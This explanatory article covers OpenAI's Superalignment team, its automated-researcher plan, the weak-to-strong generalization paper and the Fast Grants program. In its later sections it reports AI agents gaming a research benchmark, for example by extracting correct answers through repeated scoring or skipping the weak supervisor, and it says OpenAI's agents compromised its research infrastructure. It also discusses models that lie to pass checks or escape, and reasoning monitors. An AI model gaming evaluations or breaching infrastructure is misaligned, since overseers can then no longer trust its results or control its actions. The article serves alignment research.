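# OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants in the Superalignment Team's Strategy and Compute Pledge

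## What was the Superalignment team, and how did it plan to align superintelligence?

Superalignment was a research team at OpenAI from July 2023 to May 2024. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people intend, and superalignment, the problem the team worked on, means doing this for superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans across most or all fields. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the problem. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research, then run it on a very large scale until it had solved the rest of the problem. In December 2023, the team also opened the Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million program for researchers outside the company.

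### Why human feedback would stop working

In 2023 OpenAI aligned its models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs and mark the ones they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and further training pushes the original model toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, told Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a July 2023 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that RLHF had worked better than he expected. On tasks that customers were paying for, people preferred early versions of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to a model a hundred times larger without this training.

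The process starts with human supervision, which is its weak point. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the post that opened the grants program, gives the example of a superhuman model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No person can reliably tell whether that code is safe to run. A rater can still score it, so training does not visibly break, but it rewards whatever looks right to someone who cannot check it. Leike described this as training a model "to tell you what you want to hear". Volume makes the problem worse, since he was picturing AI systems that do the work of millions of people, far more than anyone could read.

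### The announcement of July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, said that the company had no solution for controlling a superintelligent AI. OpenAI thought that one could arrive within the decade and named human extinction among the possible outcomes. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, would lead the team with Leike, the company's head of alignment. OpenAI also pledged to use 20% of the compute (processing capacity) it had secured by then on the problem.

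The first members came from OpenAI's earlier alignment team and from other groups in the company. Leike told Filan that the earlier team had two halves. "Practical alignment" worked on GPT-4, and after ChatGPT's success this kind of work spread to other teams and probably involved more than a hundred people. "Scalable alignment" worked on problems that did not exist yet, and it became Superalignment. The team had about 20 people in July 2023. Leike expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year and thought the team was unlikely to pass a hundred within the four years, because he expected the growth to come from AI.

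OpenAI's stated goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", which runs to mid-2027. Working backward from that date, Leike wanted the team to have techniques it trusted to align an automated researcher by mid-2025, and to have mostly finished the researcher itself by mid-2026. That would leave one year to align superintelligence, and Leike admitted that he did not know what a solution would look like and doubted that anyone did. The schedule makes sense only if machines do most of the last year's work, and Leike spoke of automated researchers doing thousands of years' worth of research every week.

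The dates also assumed that good enough models would exist. The team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it "just not smart enough". Leike reasoned that if model progress stalled, the project would run late, but the problem would also be less urgent. OpenAI specified in a footnote that a solution had to include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. Leike said the team would have to tell the public if it missed its goal.

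### The automated alignment researcher

Leike pictured AI taking over one type of task after another from everyone at once, rather than replacing employees one by one. He divided the tasks into two kinds. The first was ordinary machine learning work, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it, and reading the results. He expected the wider industry to automate this anyway. The second was questions particular to alignment, such as which experiment would improve oversight or what to do after a given paper. The team's own job was to automate these.

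He wanted 99% or 99.9% of the work automated. If human time is the bottleneck, researchers who still do 10% of the tasks can get ten times as much done, while those who do 1% can get a hundred times as much done, and those who do 0.1% a thousand times. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, which are presumably the hardest to hand over.

The first automated researcher's job would be to align a somewhat better version of itself, rather than superintelligence directly. That version would then align the next, and so on. With more compute, OpenAI could run more copies and so do more research. Leike summed up the bet as turning compute into alignment.

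All this requires that the first system in the series be trustworthy, and OpenAI divided that problem into training, validation and a stress test.

Training needs feedback on work that humans cannot judge alone. One source is scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people evaluate AI. In the simplest version, one model writes code and another critiques it. A person who would have missed a bug can often recognize it after reading the critique, and can then give the first model correct feedback. Together, the person and the assistant model can supervise a model on harder tasks, and the process repeats. Scalable oversight depends on a principle Leike repeated several times, that evaluating work is easier than producing it.

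Filan was not sure the process would converge on the truth. An assistant that learns from human approval might learn to write critiques that merely sound good, and people would then get better at spotting things that only seem wrong. Leike accepted the concern and wanted to measure the problem. Researchers can plant a subtle flaw in a piece of work and train a model to tell the flawed version from the original, which shows how well the model can detect the flaw. Then they count how often the model mentions the flaw when it writes a critique. Leike called the difference between the two measures the discriminator-critique gap. A large gap means the model can detect flaws that its critiques leave out.

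Even with assistants, people will look at only a sample of what an AI system does. OpenAI therefore also wanted to understand generalization, meaning whether a model that learns from easy problems people can grade will behave as intended on problems too hard for them to grade. This work led to the weak-to-strong experiments of December 2023.

Validation has to distinguish a model that is trying to help from one that only pretends to. Good training scores cannot do this, because both models would earn them. Leike wanted tests that play no direct part in training, so that training does not select models for passing them. OpenAI's plan for validation included automated searches for problematic behavior (robustness) and for problems in the model's internal workings (automated interpretability). Earlier in 2023, its researchers had used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2,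 a much older and smaller model. Leike conceded that the explanations were generally not very good, but he liked that the method covered an entire model and that a language model could score the results. He thought interpretability was neither necessary nor sufficient for solving alignment.

For the stress test, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them. The models' hidden goals should be harmless, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase or running a Python command that does nothing. Leike ruled out training a model to copy itself out of the company's systems, in case the model became good at it. He wanted to find out how much help a model needs before it can lie consistently enough to pass every check.

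### The problem of trust

An AI system that can do alignment research has to be smart, creative, able to plan, and knowledgeable about how AI systems go wrong. Filan suggested to Leike that this combination might itself be dangerous. OpenAI would have little reason to trust the system's research unless it could make the system safe, but if it could do that, it is unclear what would be left for the system to solve.

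Leike replied that the first system has to meet a much lower standard, because it only has to be trustworthy on one narrow kind of work, at roughly human level, whereas a superintelligence would have to be safe at everything. It could work on small, self-contained tasks that people string together, so it would not need long-term goals. It could also be inefficient, because nobody has to sell it. Researchers can measure the skills that would make it dangerous, such as coherent lying or escaping with a copy of itself, and compare them with its usefulness. He said that which skills arrive first is an empirical question.

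The part about small tasks is the least convincing. Filan pointed out that "look at the results and decide what to do next" is a small task only for someone with the whole project in mind. Leike proposed putting the broader goals into the prompt and having people judge each proposed step. This approach depends on people recognizing good alignment research. Leike thought they could, much as peer reviewers can assess a study with far less work than it took to do. He gave some version of the plan an 85% chance of success, up from about 60% a year earlier. A play-money prediction market stood at 15%, though on the harder question of success within four years.

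*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, criticizes this reliance on human judgment. It argues that the plan could end in disaster even if the AI agents are not secretly working against anyone. Researchers cannot release a dangerous system to find out whether it misbehaves, so they have to infer its alignment from indirect evidence such as honesty tests, and then combine many such results into one estimate of risk. Both steps lack clear criteria, and people make systematic errors when judging them. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents with the same weights and training data also tend to err in the same direction, so ten studies that agree may be little stronger evidence than one.

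Peer reviewers make such mistakes too, but in most sciences later experiments expose them. Here the mistakes might be exposed only after a misaligned system has been released. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful about the large part of the field that is empirical and resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. The two positions are compatible, because Leike's principle looks fairly reliable for single experiments but much weaker for the overall judgment that a system is safe to deploy.

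Other critics rejected the project's premise. In July 2023 the entrepreneur Liron Shapira published an opinion piece in The Information headlined "OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead". Leike himself called the plan "somewhat crazy" because OpenAI would use AI to solve a problem it was creating by building AI. A pause would have given alignment researchers more time, but it would also have delayed the tools OpenAI hoped to use for the research, since the plan needed models well beyond GPT-4. Leike did worry about the pressure not to stop. He described a situation in which a finished model is probably safe, but experts are not quite sure and the company loses a fortune each week it waits. His remedy was to measure alignment better.

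### Where the plan stands in 2026

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left, according to the explainer *What is superalignment?*. The company still plans to build an automated researcher, but on a later timetable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about eight months after the Superalignment deadline. Leike's team wanted a system to do alignment research and left the automation of other AI research to others. OpenAI now wants one system to advance both, arguing that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

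By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded still needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a very small share of the agents' output. Plans are short, so that measure may understate the agents' part in them, but OpenAI also wrote that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. So humans still do much of the work in Leike's second bucket. OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks.

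The most direct trials of the 2023 idea come from Anthropic, a rival company. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weak one. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and closed 23% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the fully trained strong model. The copies closed 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. Their best method produced no statistically significant gain on a production model, and some copies tried to game the scoring. One skipped the weak supervisor and had the strong model pick the most common answer.

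By August, Anthropic had a stronger result. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours correcting alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and closed 65% of the distance to a perfect safety score. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. Sonnet's work is close to the step Leike had described, in which one system aligns a better one. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 transcripts from the wider study. In the full report, Anthropic explained that it had chosen failures with objective benchmarks, and cited Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of automating research that people cannot reliably judge. The trials do not answer the objection for that kind of research.

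Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, still backs the plan. In his 6 September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) put "building an automated AI researcher, iterating with it on the alignment problem" among the company's top priorities. He considered the ability to validate alignment techniques arguably more important at present than the techniques themselves. OpenAI hopes to do this mainly by monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but he reported that the company could rely on this less and less. He concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. This partly agrees with Shapira's position, but Pachocki wants the slowdowns alongside the automated researcher.

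OpenAI says it discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and that it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In November, it began letting four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its models' alignment and its monitoring systems on site, under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Leike told Filan in 2023 that his team was badly placed to audit OpenAI because it was part of the company.

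## Why were the grants announced with the weak-to-strong generalization paper?

OpenAI published the Superalignment team's first paper and opened the grants program on the same day, 14 December 2023. Outsiders could work on the problem in the paper. Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment with, but the team had found a stand-in that needed only two ordinary language models, one small and one large. The launch post, OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), lists the grants and the release of the paper's code as ways to "kickstart more research in this area".

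People supervising a superhuman system would be weak supervisors of a stronger learner. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) set up an analogous case, with a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the superhuman system. They measured how well the large model did a task after learning it from the small one. Collin Burns, the first author, thought this filled a gap. In a preview talk of the same title, he told machine learning researchers that some alignment work was theory about future systems, with no experiments to correct it, while most of the experimental work ignored problems that only future systems would cause (Burns, 2023).

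The large model might copy the small model's mistakes, because training pushes it to reproduce the small model's answers. But it has already learned a great deal from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It may already be able to do the task, in which case even poor answers from the small model could be enough to show it which task is wanted. The authors hoped for this second outcome, which they called weak-to-strong generalization.

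### The experiment

For each task, the researchers trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on half of the data with correct answers. They used it to label the other half, with some errors, and trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do the task at its best, and called this score the strong ceiling.

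The main measure is performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling that the large model covers when it learns from weak labels:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the large model gets 75% after learning from the supervisor, and the same model gets 90% after learning from correct answers. The large model has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap between 60% and 90%, so PGR is 50%. If it did no better than its supervisor, PGR would be zero. A PGR of 50% can still leave a lot of errors. In this example, the large model is wrong 25% of the time, two and a half times as often as it would be after learning from correct answers.

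All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. In the paper, "GPT-2-level" refers to a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself. The researchers turned 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. They also used chess puzzles, where the model had to name the best move, and the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where it had to predict which of two replies a person had preferred.

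Students outperformed their supervisors on almost every task, but the margin varied widely between tasks. On the language tasks, PGR was above 20% even with the weakest supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess, it was close to zero with the weakest supervisors but could pass 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. On the ChatGPT preference data, plain training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This result is the most worrying because RLHF depends on predicting human preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

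An audience member at the preview talk asked whether the large model would do better if it ignored the weak labels. Burns conceded that at the size of GPT-4, asking the model directly was competitive on some tasks, though it was much worse for smaller models. In the paper's chess results, large models that learned from very weak supervisors sometimes played worse than the same models did with no extra training. PGR doesn't show this because its zero point is the supervisor's score, not the large model's score without extra training.

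### Training the student to disagree

With unlimited data, plain training should turn the student into a perfect copy of its supervisor, and PGR would fall to zero. The researchers saw early signs of this. When the two models were far apart in size, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then dropped well before the end of the first pass through the data, because the student had started to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

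Their remedy was to add a confidence term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f(x), f_w(x)) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f(x), \hat f(x))$$

Here $f(x)$ and $f_w(x)$ are the probabilities that the student and the supervisor give to "yes". CE, or cross-entropy, measures how badly a prediction fits its target. The first part is ordinary training on weak labels. In the second part, $\hat f(x)$ is the student's own prediction rounded to yes or no, so this part rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction. The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students.

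For example, the supervisor might give "yes" a 30% probability while the student's prediction is strongly "yes". Without the extra term, training pulls the student toward 0.3, which amounts to "no". With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so the student's answer stays "yes".

On the language tasks, adding this term raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, which then performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5. For smaller students, the term made results slightly worse. The method also benefited somewhat from how the data was designed. The researchers set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes", which suited datasets they had balanced to contain about as many yeses as noes. They acknowledged that this step is practical only when there are few possible answers,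 though in most cases it made little difference.

In February 2024, Burns and Izmailov presented the work on OpenAI's forum (*Weak to Strong Generalization*, 2024). A listener was worried by the confidence term, which encourages a strong model to put its own judgment ahead of its supervisor's, and wondered how alignment would pass from the supervisor to the strong model. Burns replied that in the future case people would be the supervisors, trying to convey what they want to a model that already understands it. He did not picture an aligned small model passing its values to a bigger one.

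That answer depends on the model having no aims of its own. Burns and colleagues assumed that a pretrained model would be highly intelligent but would not have long-term goals or be deceiving anyone, though they did not think their assumptions were necessarily valid. If this assumption is false, the confidence term could reinforce a model's bad judgments along with its good ones.

The paper also contains a small trial of the team's wider plan, in which each system aligns a slightly better one. The researchers put two models of intermediate size between a small model and a very large one, and each taught the next. In chess, this worked considerably better than having the small model teach the large one directly, and accuracy kept rising with the size of the student instead of leveling off. It helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on the preference data.

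The researchers did improve PGR there, by roughly 10 to 20 points, when they first trained the large model on the text of the ChatGPT conversations without showing it which replies people had preferred. Also stopping the training at the best moment brought PGR to 30% to 40%, but they did not count this as a valid method because they needed the correct answers to find that moment.

### Where the analogy is weak

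The authors were most concerned about imitation. A future model trained on an enormous amount of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a human judge would say, including the judge's mistakes. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting the mistakes of a small language model. The larger students in the experiment copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than the smaller ones did, which surprised the researchers. Real superhuman models could easily do the opposite.

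To see how much copying might matter, the researchers made it trivial by writing the supervisor's answer into every question. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to under 5% with the confidence term. This case is deliberately extreme, since no human judge's verdict will be printed in the question, but it means the good results depended on errors that were hard to copy. A related test supports this. A student could learn to disregard errors the researchers introduced at random, but it gained very little from an equally accurate supervisor whose errors it could reproduce exactly.

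A second problem is that people can already do most of the tasks in the experiment. GPT-4's pretraining data probably included similar questions with human answers, and knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to draw out. The team's evidence on this point came from an experiment that used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a newer model that had learned from unlabeled pictures. The newer model became considerably more accurate than AlexNet. So, at least for recognizing objects, a model can outperform its supervisor without having seen the answers in advance.

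It is also hard to tell whether the method has worked on a truly superhuman task, because calculating PGR requires correct answers and nobody will have them. When a listener raised this at the preview talk, Burns suggested checking how many different ways of generalizing would fit the same labels. If there are several and they lead to very different predictions, people should not trust the result. He described this as mostly future work.

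### Later work on the method

Other researchers took up the problem quickly. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites studies that apply the idea to vision and reasoning, combine it with debate between models, or test it on misleading correlations. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), theorists have mainly asked when a student outperforms its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's advantage is at least as large as its disagreement with the teacher. This fits the 2023 finding that students do better when they are free to disagree. The 2025 paper traces the main limits to the teacher's quality and the training objective, and warns against training for too long.

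Much of the practical work deals with mistakes in the weak labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that discarding doubtful labels leaves lower-quality questions, and the student then does badly on hard ones. A two-stage procedure that improves both the labels and the questions reached a PGR of up to 100% for some models on mathematics problems. The method in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) skips weak labels that are likely to do harm, and it beat methods that always use them on three of OpenAI's own benchmarks. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that the popular techniques for refining weak labels still fall well short of what should be possible.

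Later work has also made some progress on preference data, where the 2023 methods did worst. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives more weight to labels that the weak model is confident about. In one test on four online advice forums, the resulting models averaged 56.6% on a score assigned by a separate preference model, compared with 55.8% when all weak labels counted equally. The gain was small, and for the larger of the two student models, the weighting lowered the score on two of the forums.

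Anthropic's automated researchers, which reached a PGR of 97% in April 2026, were also working on chat preferences. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who both co-wrote the 2023 paper, took part in the study. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents were free to use methods that went beyond generalization from weak labels. One idea that scored 93% was to look inside the strong model for a signal that separates true from false, and give more weight to training examples where the supervisor's label matched it. The intuition, as in 2023, is that the answer is already in the strong model.

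The 97% figure should be treated with some caution. Both models were small, with half a billion and four billion parameters, and the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods to the test. Some extracted the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether PGR went up or down. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught gaming the test.

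The better evidence comes from tests of the winning method on subjects it was not developed for, where it recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The runner-up recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic said the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, used the agents' most effective method. Wen and colleagues identify the method used as a different one, which had scored 78% in the original experiment and added half a point on Sonnet 4, within the range of chance. The 97% method may therefore never have been tried at that scale. The study also does little to solve the imitation problem, since the student presumably had no more practice at predicting its small teacher's mistakes than GPT-4 had in 2023.

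### The launch of 14 December 2023

Most of this later work was possible because the experiment is cheap to run. It works with any pair of models, needs no human judges, and produces a number that researchers can use to judge whether an idea has helped. Newcomers to alignment research had rarely found work so close to ordinary machine learning, and Burns made this a large part of his pitch to outsiders.

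Burns and colleagues also left several problems open for other researchers. These included explaining why preference data gave such poor results and estimating a student model's errors without correct answers. They suggested having third-graders supervise the strongest available models, to check whether human mistakes resemble those of a small model. They also wanted to know whether a reward model trained on weak labels would stay reliable when another model was optimized against it, as happens in RLHF.

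OpenAI did not share everything needed for a full replication. It published code, but the ChatGPT preference data was proprietary, and the paper's charts omit the names of the individual language datasets for confidentiality. Outsiders could repeat the procedure on their own models, but they could not use the original data to check the result that mattered most for RLHF.

OpenAI credited five of the paper's twelve authors, including Burns, Izmailov, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, as contributors to the grants announcement. It put weak-to-strong generalization first among the research directions it wanted to fund, ahead of interpretability and scalable oversight. Burns and Izmailov later compared the effort to RLHF, which OpenAI's alignment team had helped develop in 2017 and which took a few years to reach products. They hoped to lay the groundwork for another such technique before anyone needed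 it.

The original offer was tied more closely to the paper. Burns gave his preview talk at an alignment workshop in New Orleans on 10 and 11 December, just before the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Tan (2024), in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, reports 149 attendees from universities, nonprofits and the large AI companies. Burns told them that OpenAI would award more than $2 million in prizes over the following year for the best work building on the paper, and another $7 million in grants for weak-to-strong generalization and other areas of superalignment.

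OpenAI never awarded the prizes. According to a note above the transcript of the talk, the money went into the Superalignment Fast Grants instead, but the note gives no reason. The launch post mentions only the $10 million grants program. Grants pay for researchers' time and computers in advance, whereas prizes for finished work suit people who already have both. The change also loosened the connection with the paper, because the prize money had been meant only for weak-to-strong research, which now had to compete for grants with every other direction on OpenAI's list.

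## How were the grants meant to build the field outside OpenAI, and what is known of the result?

OpenAI hoped the grants would bring people into alignment research who had never worked on it. It never set out its reasoning in one place, but the argument can be pieced together from its posts and talks. OpenAI saw alignment as a machine learning problem. It thought easy gains were left because the field was young, but most of the people who could make those gains were working on something else. Quick grants would draw some of them in, and every lab could benefit because they would publish their results.

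### The case for newcomers

In July 2023, OpenAI called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and urged people who had succeeded in machine learning to switch to alignment. OpenAI also said on the grants program's page that the problem was solvable.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, had made this case before the team existed. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (Aschenbrenner, March 2023), he estimated that the world had about 300 alignment researchers and at least 100,000 people in machine learning. OpenAI had about 400 employees, of whom about seven worked on aligning superhuman systems. He thought the company would gladly have hired more, but few great researchers were working on the problem. His worldwide totals are rough, and he inferred the 100,000 figure partly from attendance at a single conference. On those numbers, the alignment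 field would more than quadruple if one machine learning researcher in a hundred switched to it.

Aschenbrenner, however, doubted that small grants were enough. He compared the alignment research of the time to fighting covid by "giving a few grants to random research labs", and called for billion-dollar projects on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine program. Nine months later, he announced the grant program on his website and wrote that he was excited to have made it happen. Its $10 million budget was about 1% of the cost of a billion-dollar project like those he had called for.

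Some of his readers rejected the first step. One replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that people, companies and countries have conflicting values, so no AI system could be aligned with all of them, and that faith in a technical solution encourages the industry to go faster. Another reader answered that a system aligned with almost any psychologically normal person would be an acceptable outcome for humans. Aschenbrenner's own target was narrower. He only wanted AI to do reliably what its operator tells it, which is much closer to a machine learning problem but leaves open who the operator should be. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* also appeared, doubted that the field lacked money and better machine learning talent.

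The claim about easy gains came mainly from the weak-to-strong experiments. "I think you can do much better than us," Burns told the researchers in New Orleans. He expected ideas from related areas, such as robustness, to carry over. He also told them that they did not have to care about alignment to find the problem interesting, because it is natural to ask when a student can outperform its teacher. Later work, such as the work by Anthropic's automated researchers, partly supports his claim, but so far the easy gains have mostly been in small experiments.

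### The terms

OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. The grants ran for one to two years, and OpenAI expected recipients to spend them mainly on computing, salaries, students and data from human participants. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and the company was "actively looking" for people who wanted to try it for the first time. Applications were open for two months, until 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

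Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI told applicants that it hoped to pay the computing money directly to students, so that they could decide how to use it without going through their universities. This would let a student work on alignment even in a department where nobody else did. OpenAI hoped to continue the fellowship after the first year if it went well.

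Grantees only had to send OpenAI a brief email every quarter and make their results public at the end. OpenAI would invite them to a Slack workspace with its own researchers and others in the field, and it planned to hold office hours. This was much less involved than supervision, and it suited established academics better than beginners, who might need someone to tell them which problems were worth spending a year on.

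Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, paid part of the $10 million, but OpenAI said in its announcement only that it launched the program "in partnership" with him. A commenter on Yadav's Effective Altruism Forum post about the program wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic organization, and that OpenAI was publicizing and administering the program. The commenter cited no source. *OpenAI thinks superhuman AI is coming*, Best of AI's summary of a TechCrunch article, describes Schmidt's share only as "a portion". If the commenter was right, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million.

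### Fifty grants from 2,700 applications

Zhiyuan Li, an assistant professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), received a grant jointly with Sanjeev Arora of Princeton. TTIC's *Research Highlight* on Li reports that OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 applicants, or about 1.9%. It dates the award to April 2024, weeks after OpenAI's mid-March deadline for answering applicants, though OpenAI may have made its decision before Li was officially named a recipient. To finish within four weeks, OpenAI would have had to judge almost a hundred applications a day.

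If OpenAI gave out the whole $10 million, the average grant was $200,000. At most two of the 50 grants could have been for the full $2 million, because a third would have left less than the $100,000 minimum for each of the others. Most grants must have been near the bottom of the range, enough to fund a student or two and some computing.

The 2,700 applications are the best evidence for the claim that willing researchers existed outside the field. That is nine times Aschenbrenner's estimate of the number of alignment researchers. But applying takes little effort, and the total doesn't show how many applicants were any good or how many already worked on alignment. It does suggest that funding was scarcer than interest. OpenAI turned away about 2,650 applicants, and even if only one in ten had a sound proposal, that would be five times as many people as it funded.

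OpenAI does not appear to have published a full list of the recipients or an evaluation of the program. The available information comes from universities' announcements and acknowledgements in papers, which are a biased sample. The grantees described below all worked on weak-to-strong generalization, but most of the 50 may not have.

### What some of the grantees worked on

Chien-Ju Ho, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis (WashU), received $133,000 to study how and when weak human supervision can improve a strong model, according to WashU's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models*. He drew an analogy to chess, where a weak player may learn more from someone slightly better than from a world champion, whose games reach positions the weak player will never see. He wanted to test whether human supervision that is weak compared with the model can be useful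 in a similar way. His project is closer to the real problem than OpenAI's own experiment, which had no human supervisors.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) acknowledges a Superalignment Fast Grant for part of its funding. It tries to explain why a student model does not simply copy its teacher's mistakes. In one example, the teacher is a crude rule that labels any text containing "incredible" as positive and any text containing "horrible" as negative, and skips the rest. A student that only counts words can match this rule perfectly by looking for the same two words, in which case it learns nothing else. A student that starts from a pretrained language model's representation of the text does better than the rule on the texts the rule labels, and reasonably well on those the rule skips.

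Existing theory could not explain this. If the teacher mislabels 10% of the texts, one earlier bound guaranteed only that the student would mislabel at most 36% of them, so the student could still be much worse than its teacher.

The explanation that Lang and colleagues propose depends on neighbors, meaning examples that resemble each other, such as paraphrases of one text. Suppose a text with a wrong label has many neighbors with correct labels. A good student usually gives neighbors the same answer, so if it copies the wrong label, it will also get many of the neighbors wrong. Training penalizes those extra errors, and the student does better to ignore the bad label. The condition that makes this work is called expansion:

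$$P(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid A) > c\,P(U \mid B)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are two groups of examples, such as those with correct labels and those with wrong ones. $U$ is any large enough part of $B$, and $\mathcal{N}(U)$ contains all the neighbors of examples in $U$. If $c$ is 2, any tenth of $B$ has neighbors that make up more than a fifth of $A$. Earlier results of this kind required a student that never, or almost never, changes its answer between neighbors. Lang and colleagues need this to hold only on average, which is more realistic. They also prove that researchers can check for expansion with a limited amount of data, and found it in their own fairly small experiments.

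Their theory suggests that human supervision would fail when people are consistently persuaded by a certain kind of wrong answer. Similar answers would then be mislabeled too, leaving few correct labels among them to correct the student model's mistake. Burns and colleagues had the same worry about errors that are easy to imitate.

Li, Arora and their coauthors proved that the effect does not require an advanced model like GPT-4. It also occurs in random feature networks, which have only two layers, the first of them random and never trained. In this setting, wider networks are stronger. They also proved a limit on how far the student can outperform its teacher. In October 2026, Oliveira and Paquette showed in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* that a student can reach this limit under certain assumptions. Its error then shrinks with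 the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. With other stopping times or more complicated tasks, the advantage can be smaller or disappear. The stopping time therefore matters even in a very simple model, as it did in OpenAI's experiments.

Other researchers have used the grantees' results, as the last step of the theory of change requires. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) extends the framework of Lang and colleagues to show what kind of training data produces weak-to-strong generalization. However, these papers explain the effect without giving labs a method they could use directly in training, so they help other theorists more than they help anyone align a model.

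It is harder to tell how much of this work the grants caused. Lang and colleagues published in May 2024, about a month after TTIC says Li and Arora received their award, so they had probably done most of the work before any money arrived. Their paper also grew out of an older field, weak supervision, which studies how to train models on cheap, unreliable labels. This supports Burns's claim that expertise from elsewhere would be useful, but it suggests that some grantees were already close to the problem. Other researchers took up the problem without OpenAI's money. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), another follow-up to the OpenAI paper, had funding from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and a Beijing city program. The published code and the low cost of the experiment may have attracted as many people as the grants did.

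### Whose agenda, and whose models

A company that pays for outside research can steer a small field toward its own ideas. OpenAI drew up the list of topics, put its newest idea first and ran the program. Academics who need money have a reason to write the proposals a funder wants, and in 2024 a few million dollars was a lot for a field of a few hundred people. However, OpenAI left the list open, included other topics such as honesty, adversarial robustness and tests of model behavior, and asked for little beyond a quarterly email and public results. Those terms protect grantees' freedom after the award, but they do less for a researcher who thinks OpenAI's whole approach is wrong and has to ask OpenAI for a grant to show it.

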